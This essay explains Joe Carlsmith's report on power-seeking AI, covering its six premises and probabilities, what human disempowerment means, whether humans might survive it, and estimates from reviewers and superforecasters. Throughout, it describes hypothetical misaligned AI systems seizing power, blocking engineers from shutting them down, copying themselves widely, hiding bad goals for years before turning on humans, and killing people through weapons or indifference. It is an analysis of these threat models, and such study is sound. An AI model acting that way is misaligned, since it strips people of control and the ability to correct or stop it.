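# Human disempowerment and human death in Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

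## The report and its six-premise argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the danger that advanced AI systems will permanently take power from nearly all humans without anyone having intended it. Carlsmith makes the case in six premises about the years up to 2070, assigns a probability to each, and multiplies them to get a probability of about 5% for an existential catastrophe. He uses that term more broadly than the many people who take it to mean human extinction. In his argument, the catastrophe is the loss of a good future through a loss of human power, whether or not the humans who lose power survive.

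Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization whose causes include global health, farm animal welfare and risks from AI. He joined in 2019, when it was starting a team called Worldview Investigations to examine and write down the beliefs behind its choice of causes. In his November 2025 post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalled that an early summary of the hypotheses on the team's list was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The power-seeking report was part of the work on "AI bad". When he posted it for comment in April 2021, as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that the views in it were rough and unstable, and were his own rather than Open Philanthropy's.

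He added a note with a higher estimate in May 2022 and put the report on the preprint server arXiv that June. In March 2023, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he announced an edit less than half as long. Oxford University Press published the shorter version on 2 September 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Carlsmith has since moved to the AI company Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, according to *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile on the website of the research group Forethought.

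### The terms

Carlsmith takes the concept of existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defined it in his 2020 book *The Precipice* as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Carlsmith's wording is a little looser. He describes an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilization could realistically take. Extinction is the obvious case, but a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also qualify, even if billions of people lived under it. Ord adds that "humanity" should cover any new kinds of moral agents that humans create, so the definition is about the value of the future and only indirectly about the human species.

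The definition doesn't settle which futures still count as reachable, a problem Carlsmith discusses in a long footnote. Ord suggests, as one simple approach, measuring our potential by the best future open to us. But a totalitarian regime, or AI systems in charge of the world, could still choose a wonderful future if they wanted to, in the same sense that a person standing at a window could jump out even though they won't. If that is enough to make a future reachable, very little short of extinction could destroy humanity's potential. Weighting futures by their probability avoids this problem, but then the news that the universe is smaller than astronomers thought would count as an existential catastrophe, because it would lower the expected value of the future. Carlsmith leaves the matter open and invites readers to substitute their own definition. His argument seems to need something like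 the probability-weighted reading, because AI systems that had taken control could still, in principle, build a splendid world.

Carlsmith worries about systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, makes plans but models only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. Carlsmith deliberately made these conditions fairly easy to meet. An APS system need not match humans at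 everything, and some APS systems might not be very threatening.

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that results from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI trader that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, not misaligned. He likens a misaligned AI to an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation.

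Power is whatever helps many different agents achieve many different things, such as money, computing resources, energy, influence, or not being switched off. Carlsmith's example of an electrical grid shows why an AI system might seek it. Suppose an AI runs a grid that should supply two towns, and a flaw in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and perhaps very harmful, but it doesn't threaten the wider world. Now suppose the system breaks into other computers to get more processing power for working out how to supply town A, or blocks the engineers who try to take it off the grid. Its objective is still only to supply town A, but extra computing power and continued control help with that objective, as they would with almost any other.

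The general claim that capable agents with very different goals will tend to seek power for this reason is called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith offers a small piece of evidence from an OpenAI experiment, in which researchers trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for spotting them. Yet the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and later to take the ramp the seekers were using and lock it inside their room. Carlsmith does not rely heavily on this result, because the environment was very simple and nobody was training the agents not to take things.

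### The premises and the arithmetic

The table lists the six premises in shortened form, with the probabilities Carlsmith published in April 2021. All six premises concern the period up to 2070. The running product, calculated here from his figures, is the probability that a premise and all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
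| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
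| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Every probability after the first is conditional on the premises before it. The 40% in the fifth row, the disempowerment premise, is therefore not Carlsmith's estimate that AI will disempower humanity. It is his estimate for a world where APS systems are feasible, the incentives to build them are strong, safe ones are much harder to build, and misaligned ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage. To get the overall probability of disempowerment one has to multiply down the column:

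0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.054

Multiplying by the 0.95 of the catastrophe premise gives 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

Carlsmith admits that he supports some of his numbers better than others. The 65% for feasibility comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which the report does not defend at length. The 80% for the second premise reflects how useful planning and awareness seem for the work people want AI to do. The remaining 20% is mostly the chance that collections of specialized systems could do that work without them. He was least sure how to think about the third premise. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but in practice a system only has to avoid seeking power in the circumstances it actually meets, and developers have some control over those. On the disempowerment premise, he points out that a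 trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas by his count, is far short of the whole species losing control of its affairs, and that governments and companies might begin to respond effectively before things went that far.

None of the six premises is about death. The only measure of harm in them is financial, the trillion-dollar threshold. People might well die in events that do so much damage, but the argument doesn't require it. The disempowerment premise is a prediction about who ends up in control, and the catastrophe premise is a judgement about how much that matters for the future. Someone could accept the prediction and reject the judgement, for instance because they expected the AI systems to do something good with the world. Carlsmith gives the catastrophe premise a probability of 95%, so it lowers the total by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A reader who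 gave it 50% would end up with a total of 2.7%.

In an appendix, Carlsmith recasts the argument with three premises instead of six, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. The shorter version combines disempowerment and catastrophe in one premise, so it no longer separates out the question of whether disempowerment would itself be a catastrophe. He tried it because the number of premises can distort the result. Someone who never assigns any premise more than 90% will get at most 53% with six premises but up to 73% with three, just because the argument is divided differently.

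Carlsmith also multiplied low and high estimates for the premises, which gave results from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Even on his own assumptions, the product is a lower bound, because AI systems could take power without all the premises being true. For example, researchers might build an APS system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

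### Later estimates and a later critic

Carlsmith soon raised his 5% estimate. In a March 2022 talk to students at Harvard, later published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he said that he had raised his numbers, "especially for premises two through five", and that his estimate was now above 10%. The note he added to the report in May gives the same figure. He never published a new breakdown with it, so the table cannot be redone for 2022. His remarks at Harvard suggest that the rise came from more worry about AI systems taking power, and that the step from disempowerment to catastrophe played little part.

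In his farewell post of November 2025, Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy "the entire future of the human species". Unlike the report's estimate, this one has no 2070 deadline, and he does not tie it to the six premises. He still names two outcomes when he describes the danger, "extinction or full-scale disempowerment", and he names both again in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where the fear is that humanity "will be killed or disempowered".

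The 2021 figures are best read as one careful person's view at the time. Carlsmith judged that the AI systems of that time lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both, and GPT-3 was among his examples of an advanced model. By late 2026 AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That leaves much less room to doubt the first premise, which concerns feasibility. Treating it as certain and keeping the other 2021 numbers gives an overall probability of 7.9%, though it would be odd to update only one of the numbers.

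The argument is still in use. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad, one of the editors of the Oxford collection, chooses Carlsmith's version as a leading statement of the case and then attacks it. He keeps all six premises, including the last, which he labels "Catastrophe". His one change is to treat the premises as unconditional claims. That suits his purpose of assessing the arguments for them, but Carlsmith's probabilities no longer fit premises in that form.

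Thorstad criticizes instrumental convergence, which supports both the claim that safe systems are much harder to build and the claim that misaligned ones will seek power. He grants that power would help agents with many different goals, but it doesn't follow that they will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument requires AI systems in which no such values restrain the pursuit of power, and the known cases of training gone wrong, such as a game-playing agent that hoarded keys instead of opening chests, are very far from that.

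Carlsmith anticipated some of this. He listed instrumental convergence among the places where his abstractions were most likely to mislead, and he discussed the objection that humans do not seem all that power-hungry. He replied that most people will never try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power an agent seeks depends partly on how easily it can get it, and for a very capable AI system it might be easy. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system's other values would still restrain it then. Thorstad's evidence on this point is thin. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can produce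 the right reasons in a conversation, but not what a far more capable system would do if it could gain real power.

Thorstad mentions in passing that one could also reject the catastrophe premise, and he describes this as holding that "a future without humanity would not be catastrophic". He suggests that adding happy people might not make the world better, that our descendants might suffer, or that posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. These are reasons not to mind a world without humans, whereas Carlsmith's premise also covers a world in which humans are all still alive but no longer in charge.

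## What disempowerment means, and why death is left open

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith never formally defines disempowerment. He comes closest in the fifth premise, that misaligned power-seeking will grow "in aggregate" until it permanently disempowers "~all of humanity". He does define power, so disempowerment presumably means losing it. Readers have to get most of the detail from the conditions he attaches to the word.

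### Permanent, nearly universal and unintended

Disempowerment is permanent, unlike disasters that people recover from. Carlsmith finds it plausible that deployed AI systems will steal money, seize control of infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that humans will still contain them. He also describes a less clear-cut outcome, in which a system has copied itself so widely that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. They might then compromise by sharing power with it. Humans would not have lost power entirely, so the premise would not yet be true, but Carlsmith calls the situation dire. A system with long-term goals that had got this far would have good reason to keep gaining power, and many chances to do so.

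Carlsmith doesn't say how many people could keep their power before "nearly all" stopped being true. More importantly, his estimate covers only cases where AI systems take the power. He leaves out cases where a dictator uses obedient AI systems to rule everyone else, even though nearly all humans would lose power and the result may also be an existential catastrophe.

The condition that nobody intended the loss reflects a moral view. Carlsmith denies that humans have "some deep right" to power over AI systems. He thinks some of these systems may deserve moral concern, perhaps even political rights, and that sharing power with them may eventually be right. He wants to prevent AI systems from forcing that outcome on people who have lost control of them and do not yet understand what is at stake. A deliberate, well-informed handover would presumably not count as disempowerment in his sense,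 even if it left humans with just as little power.

### One system or many: the chimpanzee comparison

Writers on AI risk have often imagined a single system that comes to dominate the world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a unipolar scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Carlsmith's premise also covers many misaligned systems of similar ability, which could compete and cooperate in complicated ways. What matters is "whether humans have been left out". He compares our position with that of chimpanzees, who have very little power next to humans and no say in how humans use theirs, even though no single human or human institution rules the world.

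The comparison illustrates well that a group can lose power even when no single rival takes it and its rivals have no agreed plan. It is weaker as evidence that AI systems would take power, and Carlsmith points out some of the weaknesses himself. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. They also did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will have some control over how they build AI. When Carlsmith used the comparison again in a September 2025 talk at UT Austin, an audience member objected that humans never rose up against the chimpanzees in a single event. Carlsmith agreed and said the analogy had many limitations. He was using it only to show that AI systems could fight, trade and form coalitions with each other, each seeking power in its own way, until humans were "locked out".

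Carlsmith's point is about numbers and coordination, but the chimpanzees also illustrate disempowerment without extinction. They still exist, though where they live and how many there are depends heavily on human decisions.

### Why nobody has to die

The loss of power in the fifth premise is linked to the loss of value in the sixth because whoever has power decides what to do with the available resources. AI systems with faulty objectives would probably do something much less valuable with them than humans could have done. This reasoning does not depend on how many people survive. In his March 2022 talk at Harvard, Carlsmith described what is at stake as "all of the potential for what the human species might do", and people who are alive but powerless can do very little of it.

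Suppose that in one world AI systems kill everyone and spend the next billion years on something worthless. In another, they use the rest of the universe for the same worthless thing but leave eight billion people living comfortably on Earth. If most of the value at stake lies in the distant future and beyond Earth, as longtermists tend to think, the two worlds lose nearly the same amount of value. But the difference is large for the people on Earth. A reader who cares mostly about those people will want to know whether AI systems would kill them, which the six premises leave open.

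Carlsmith mostly leaves readers to infer that people could survive disempowerment. He does state that a misaligned system's main route to power could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services to earn money, renting computing power and paying people to work for it. He also suggests that developers might rid a system of any tendency to harm humans directly, but not of seeking power in other ways they hadn't intended. And he sees a real chance that he and many other people alive today will "live to see" humanity permanently lose its power. That wording would be odd for an event that killed everyone at once, although people could live to see the start of it.

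### Where Carlsmith does discuss killing

The word "extinction" appears once in the body of the report. "Kill" appears only in asides and analogies, such as an engineered virus that might kill nearly the whole global population, or a house-cleaning robot that kills people's cats. Carlsmith also writes that some developers might knowingly accept a risk of "their own permanent disempowerment/death", but he doesn't explain how the two terms are related.

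Carlsmith mentions extinction only once in the report, in a list of eleven things that could help a misaligned system gain power, such as hacking, money, secrecy and human labour. Under the last item, "destructive capacity", he writes that one salient route to disempowering humans would be "widespread destruction, coercion, and even extinction". He adds that threats of this kind could help a system pursue other ends. Extinction is therefore one possible means of disempowering people, and a system able to kill everyone might achieve its aims without doing so.

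According to footnote 160, an AI might find it useful to harm humans if they were threatening its pursuit of its objectives or competing with it for power and resources. It would not need to hate them or want to use the atoms in their bodies for something else, a familiar image in writing on AI risk. The next footnote is about how an actual war might go. AI systems might have no "return address" for a retaliatory strike, and they might keep backup copies of themselves and be immune to biological weapons. Humans would have advantages too, such as an infrastructure built around their own needs.

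Carlsmith's examples of destructive methods include biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, armed drones, surveillance and confinement. His last example is attacks on "(or sufficient indifference to)" the background conditions of human survival, by which he means food, water, air, energy and a habitable climate. An AI system that released a pathogen would be killing people on purpose, for the reasons in the footnote. The words in brackets also cover a system that could kill people without any motive to do so, for example by covering the world's farmland with power stations.

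Why people die could also affect when they die. An AI system has the most reason to remove humans as a threat while they can still fight back, and that reason should weaken once they can't. But people could go on dying from competition for resources or from the systems' indifference long after the systems had taken control.

### Garfinkel's complaint

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy. In his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he called the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the risk from misaligned AI. He most wanted further clarification of the "permanent disempowerment of ~all of humanity", the central outcome Carlsmith is trying to predict.

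Garfinkel thought humanity would clearly be disempowered if AI systems killed everyone, or if a government made up entirely of AI systems imprisoned or severely persecuted people. But he was not sure whether these were the "modal scenarios", meaning the most typical ones Carlsmith had in mind, or what else would qualify. He found it hard to assign a probability to something he could not picture. He gave the disempowerment premise 30%, against Carlsmith's 40%, but without a shared definition it is hard to know how much of that gap is a disagreement about the future.

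Carlsmith replied that Garfinkel's examples were "close to the modal scenarios I imagine". He would add cases in which nobody actively persecutes humans but they lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their ends, particularly on the cosmic scales he thinks would otherwise have been possible. Killing was therefore among the first things he pictured, even though the premises don't mention death and the argument doesn't depend on it. He took much the same position in the Austin talk four years after the report. "The classic version of this disempowerment is extinction," he said, but he did not think extinction was the central thing to focus on.

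He also offered Garfinkel something close to a definition of disempowerment. If things go badly, people will have hardly any "resource-weighted influence over the future" compared with what they could have had. Weighting by resources means, roughly, that influence counts for more when it covers more resources. By this standard, people could run their own lives and still count as disempowered if AI systems decided what happened to nearly everything else.

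### Hard cases

Garfinkel tested the concept on *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book by the economist Robin Hanson about a world run by "ems", computer emulations of human minds. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) summarize this world as a hyper-productive economy that runs too fast for ordinary humans to compete in, and where competition favours short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals. Garfinkel could see a case both for and against saying that humanity had lost its power in such a world.

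Carlsmith's answer depended first on whether the ems are human. He tends to think that literal emulations of humans are human in the sense relevant to "the empowerment of human values". On that view, humans still run Hanson's world even if every flesh-and-blood person in it is destitute or dead. Carlsmith does not draw the conclusion, but it seems to follow that biological humans could survive disempowerment, and could also die out without humans being disempowered. Garfinkel had suggested a variant in which the ems are AI systems trained to imitate people very closely, and it is harder to say whether those ems are human.

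Carlsmith thought that if the ems are not human, it matters how intentional the change was. They might take over through a long series of voluntary trades that benefited both sides, although most humans would not have wanted the result on reflection. He called this "kind of an edge case" for his definitions, and one that could matter in practice with or without ems. People would have chosen each trade without being forced or tricked, even though nobody chose the overall result. It is also unclear whether any AI system would have misbehaved. The fifth premise concerns power that AI systems gain through misaligned behaviour, and a system that trades honestly, as its designers intended, is not misaligned. A system that sold the same services to gain power its designers never intended it to have would be a much clearer case of misalignment, but customers might be unable to tell the two systems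 apart for years.

Garfinkel also imagined a misaligned system that acts as though it cares about human welfare and inequality, but resists attempts to shut it down or modify it. It would resemble a dictator who governs well and refuses to step down. Garfinkel wasn't sure this was disempowerment if the median person had about as much individual freedom as today. Carlsmith was inclined to say it was not the relevant kind, provided humans were "still free to direct tons of resources in the ways they want to".

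This answer is slightly surprising, because Carlsmith's report describes the danger as losing control of AI systems, and people who cannot remove their AI dictator have certainly lost control. His answer makes disempowerment depend on what people can do with resources rather than on who is ultimately in charge. Leaving the kindest forms of AI rule out of the definition makes disempowerment somewhat less likely, but it also makes disempowerment more likely to be a catastrophe if it happens, because humans get very little in the cases that remain.

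Carlsmith also raised a case in which AI systems "outgrow" human institutions by building a thriving economy of their own and going to space much faster than humans did, without causing any damage. This would fit his picture of people missing out on a cosmic scale, but it would fall outside his six-premise argument because the fourth premise requires something like a trillion dollars of harm.

### Losing power piece by piece

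Garfinkel also asked whether disempowerment could be piecemeal, with one set of AI systems removing a "unit" of human agency one year and a different set removing another the next. Carlsmith thought it could, but he was more optimistic about slow versions because people might notice and coordinate to prevent them. He put most weight on two faster possibilities. In one, some AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage and take nearly all the power. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways over a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years, without any coordinated rebellion or particular disaster.

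Kulveit and colleagues argue that the slow version is a serious danger in its own right, and that it could happen without coordinated power-seeking by AI systems, even if every system did what its users asked. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot function without them. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems come to do most of the work, a government can fund itself by taxing AI profits and has less reason to listen to its citizens, much like a state funded by oil revenue.

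They are also less hopeful than Carlsmith that people would notice and stop it. Voters might ask the state to protect human workers, but companies that profit from replacing those workers would use their growing wealth to influence the state. If the state paid everyone an income instead, people would depend on it at a time when it no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues use "disempowered" to mean "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which is close to what Carlsmith told Garfinkel. They distinguish two degrees. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth, for instance through investments or a basic income, but their share of economic influence shrinks towards nothing. They regard this as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls. Carlsmith's replies to Garfinkel conflict on whether this would count as disempowerment.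 People might well direct "tons of resources", which was his reason for not counting the benign dictator case, but their influence would be tiny compared with what had been possible.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich by ordinary measures. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets stop supplying what humans need because other uses pay better. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction. No AI system would have aimed to kill anyone, so these deaths would fit Carlsmith's "sufficient indifference" rather than the motives in footnote 160. His 5% estimate does not cover such a future because he excludes catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking.

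*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, lists Carlsmith's report among the conventional accounts in which AI systems "rapidly seize control". That matches what he told Garfinkel he mostly expected, but it is not quite fair to the report, in which he doesn't assume a rapid or sudden jump in AI capabilities and maintains that serious risks could arise without one. He has since put more emphasis on the dramatic version, saying in the Austin talk that he was talking about "a really recognizably violent, horrible event", not gradual disempowerment.

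## Is disempowerment a catastrophe if people survive? The reviewers' answers

Carlsmith gave the catastrophe premise 95%, the highest probability he gave any of the six premises, and wrote next to the number, "I haven't thought about this one very much." The section on this premise in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is short and contains little argument for it. Carlsmith mostly goes through reasons a world run by misaligned AI systems might turn out well and explains why he doesn't find them reassuring.

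### Reasons for optimism

It might matter less who is in charge if all sufficiently intelligent minds end up wanting similar things. Carlsmith thinks some people expect this for a bad reason, which is that certain goals are objectively right and any mind intelligent enough to see this would pursue them. If someone programs an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing. It won't come to see that winning is objectively better, or give up chess to fight poverty, even once it understands exactly what humans mean by "good". Bostrom calls the general point the orthogonality thesis: in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Carlsmith cautions that the thesis only concerns what is possible, a point he first heard from the philosopher David Chalmers. Intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice.

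Another hope is that intelligent agents will cooperate because it benefits them. Carlsmith finds this harder to evaluate. But the benefit of being nice to someone depends partly on how much power they have, and by this stage of the argument humans have almost none. He also notes that intelligent, strategic humans have committed many atrocities.

The lives of the AI systems that took over might also have value, since the systems might be conscious and enjoy their existence, or at least get what they want. Carlsmith mentions this in only one sentence, along with the possibility that the systems would be partly aligned. This is probably the biggest gap in his discussion. Ord's definition counts new kinds of moral agents as part of "humanity", so a galaxy full of flourishing AI systems might fulfil humanity's potential even if humans had no say in it. In a reply to one of his reviewers, Carlsmith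 imagines a world dominated by powerful AI systems that each try to maximize clicks on a different website, and he expects the result to be bad by human standards. But he specifies that these systems are unconscious, so he would need to say more about a world where they were conscious and enjoyed every click.

Carlsmith puts more weight on the fact that nobody chose the outcome, since he accepts that a deliberate, well-informed decision to share power with AI systems may be right. He even thinks alignment matters partly for the AI systems' sake, because if a system has moral status, giving it work it wants to do is much easier to justify than forcing it to work against its own goals. He says people currently have very little idea how to tell which systems deserve moral concern. These are good reasons to object to a forced handover, even to worthy successors. But the premise is about how good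 the resulting future would be, and outcomes that nobody chose are sometimes good.

### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews of the report. It asked the reviewers how likely disempowerment was to be an existential catastrophe, using Carlsmith's broad definition of that term, but did not ask whether the humans would die. Answers such as 98% and 50% are therefore not estimates of the chance of extinction.

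Nine reviewers gave a clear number for the catastrophe premise, with a median of 90%. They were Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI; Garfinkel; the philosophers Christian Tarsney, Ben Levinstein and David Thorstad; the forecaster Eli Lifland; the AI safety researchers Neel Nanda and Daniel Kokotajlo; and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, listed here as Anonymous 1. The last column of the table is the product of each person's two numbers, which is the probability of a catastrophic loss of power given that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

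| Reviewer | Disempowerment premise | Catastrophe premise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 75% | 23% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Levinstein | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Lifland | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| Nanda | 64% | 98% | 63% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 98% | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 95% | 38% |

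Thorstad and Kokotajlo both gave this premise 98%, though they disagree about almost everything else in the argument. Thorstad's overall probability of catastrophe was 0.00002% and Kokotajlo's was 65%. Thorstad's 2026 paper lists reasons someone might reject the premise, but as a reviewer he accepted it and rejected the predictions that come before it.

It is harder to tell where the other three reviewers stand. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the three-premise version of the argument, whose last premise combines disempowerment and catastrophe. He gave that premise 95% and said his numbers seemed a bit too low. Since the combined premise can't be more probable than any of its parts, he must have put the catastrophe step at 95% or higher. The question of survivors hardly comes up in his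 account of the danger, where his example is an AI system that spreads tiny machines through every human's bloodstream and then kills everyone at the same moment.

David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave no number for the catastrophe premise. His numbers for the first five premises multiply to 1.7% and his overall estimate was 2%, so he may have largely taken the last one for granted. The other anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist, gave a figure far below 0.1%, but may have misunderstood the question. The figure could easily be that low if it was the probability that the whole argument is true, instead of the probability of the last premise given the others.

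### Would the winning systems have bad values?

Aschenbrenner gave the lowest of the nine clear numbers. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, which date from about July 2021, he argued that any AI systems that took over would probably be only subtly misaligned. He thought people would try very hard to stop a system with terrible goals and would probably succeed, as they did with the Nazis. The systems they failed to stop would mostly be ones they weren't very worried about.

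Aschenbrenner's example is an AI that tries to maximize GDP. It understands what GDP is meant to measure, so it doesn't falsify the statistics. It might neglect opera, because GDP doesn't fully capture the value of culture, but people would be fairly well off. Aschenbrenner thought human society already does something like this, and that an AI might do it better and be more likely to settle space. He compared the typical takeover to your least favourite party winning an election.

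Carlsmith disagreed about how such a takeover would happen. He thought that in most cases where the first five premises are true, people would have wanted to stop the AI systems but been unable to. Aschenbrenner's argument also requires people to be able to tell which systems have terrible goals. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this problem, conceding that humans would be in serious trouble if AI systems behaved well for ten years, gained control of the world's armed forces and then turned on humans. But he found it somewhat implausible that the systems could keep up the deception for so long.

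The two also disagreed about how bad a slightly wrong goal would be. Carlsmith suspected that very few sets of values would produce a future people liked if a powerful system pursued them to the extreme. For example, GDP and human welfare go together today, but he expected that they no longer would if a system maximized GDP. He thought the strong default was for the systems' goals to have very little to do with anything people care about, rather than for the systems to be evil in the way the Nazis were.

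Aschenbrenner also argued that AI systems might have better values than humans. Evolution, a crude process not aimed at morality, still produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and he saw no clear reason why training an AI couldn't do the same. He therefore proposed halving the probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith was unsympathetic because he thought the values that are right for us depend heavily on what we happen to care about, and that AI systems with goals of their own would not share them by default. He asked whether Aschenbrenner really expected a system trained to maximize clicks to end up with something like human morality. He also asked whether Aschenbrenner would be undecided between pursuing the system's values and his own if it ended up caring mostly about clicks.

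Carlsmith's argument is stronger here, at least as a reply to the comparison with evolution. Human morality probably owes a lot to our ancestors living in groups, raising children and needing each other's help. A crude training process might give an AI something similar if the AI had a similar history, but the crudeness of the process is no reason to expect it.

Aschenbrenner's 50% is also hard to compare with the other reviewers' numbers. He says his 20% for the disempowerment premise mostly leaves out cases of subtle misalignment. His first argument had therefore already lowered that number, and the 50% must mainly reflect his hope that AI systems will have better values. He adds that he would have gone below 50% if he had counted more of the subtle cases as disempowerment. Multiplying his two numbers gives 10%, which is a better guide to his view. Carlsmith's equivalent figure is 38%.

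### What would humans have done with the power?

The catastrophe premise compares a future run by AI systems with one in which humans keep their power. Several reviewers had doubts about the human future. Aschenbrenner worried that people would become decadent and never leave Earth. Carlsmith was more optimistic, but he granted that someone pessimistic enough about humanity would see much less to lose.

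Garfinkel's answers to Open Philanthropy develop this doubt further. He pointed out that competition might shape future AI systems similarly whether or not anyone solved alignment, because the most successful kinds would spread. Humans who had kept their power might then end up sharing the world with similar AI systems anyway. Carlsmith said this route to convergence was helpful to keep in mind. Garfinkel also saw a possible advantage in his benign dictator, the system that cares about human welfare but refuses to step down. If people's values are likely to get worse over the generations, perhaps through random drift, a ruler who preserved today's values might be better than letting each generation decide for itself.

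His boldest suggestion was that an accidental loss of power could be morally desirable. Humans who stayed in charge might enslave AI systems, keep their numbers far below what would be best, or create systems with bad conscious experiences. Humans would also be very reluctant to give up power, so they might only lose it by accident.

This is a problem for an argument that Garfinkel had attributed to Carlsmith. In his summary of the report, Garfinkel wrote that the main justification for the catastrophe premise was that accidental disempowerment would hardly turn out better than a deliberate handover. Carlsmith said the summary was basically in line with what he had meant. But if humans would never hand over power deliberately, the alternative to accidental disempowerment is that they keep power, and they might use it badly. Carlsmith replied to Garfinkel's points about competition and the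 dictator but not to this one.

Tarsney similarly objected that, in the cases where AI systems seize power, it's plausible that humans should have given it to them. Carlsmith can't easily dismiss this, because he says himself that sophisticated AI systems may have just claims to political rights and autonomy. But AI systems could have a right to some power without having a right to nearly all of it permanently, and freeing them from slavery wouldn't require taking everything from humans. Garfinkel and Tarsney seem to have regarded these as real possibilities but not likely ones, since they still gave the premise probabilities of 75% and 80%.

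Carlsmith never estimates how good the future would be if humans kept control. Lifland wanted him to ask how likely people are to reach a stable state in which they fulfill humanity's potential. Carlsmith thought this was too broad for his project, because he would have had to consider people misusing aligned AI systems and futures that turn out mediocre without any obvious disaster. That is a fair reason to leave the question out, but a reader who thinks a mediocre future is likely has some reason to put the probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe below 95%.

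### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. In May 2023 the group's median for the catastrophe premise was 40%, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. The group gave the disempowerment premise 5%, compared with his 40%, and put the overall risk by 2070 at 1%. It was more worried than he was on the first three premises, which concern whether people will build such systems and how hard it will be to make them safe.

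The forecasters were split on the catastrophe premise when 21 of them first answered on their own, in September 2022. Nine gave it 95% or more, and eight gave it 20% or less. The median was 76.5% overall, 20% among the ten forecasters classed as AI experts, and about 95% among the eleven non-experts. The overall median fell to 40% after they had discussed the questions, other forecasters had joined them, and everyone had had a chance to update.

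Some of the AI experts' low answers look like misunderstandings, so they may not show that people who know more about AI are less afraid of being ruled by it. One expert gave this premise 10% and the whole argument 15%, but the whole argument can't be more probable than its last step given the others. Another gave 6% for the premise and 5% overall, although that person's six numbers multiply to less than 0.01%. Both may have been answering a question about the overall risk. The later discussion may have cleared this up, but the group's median went down rather than up.

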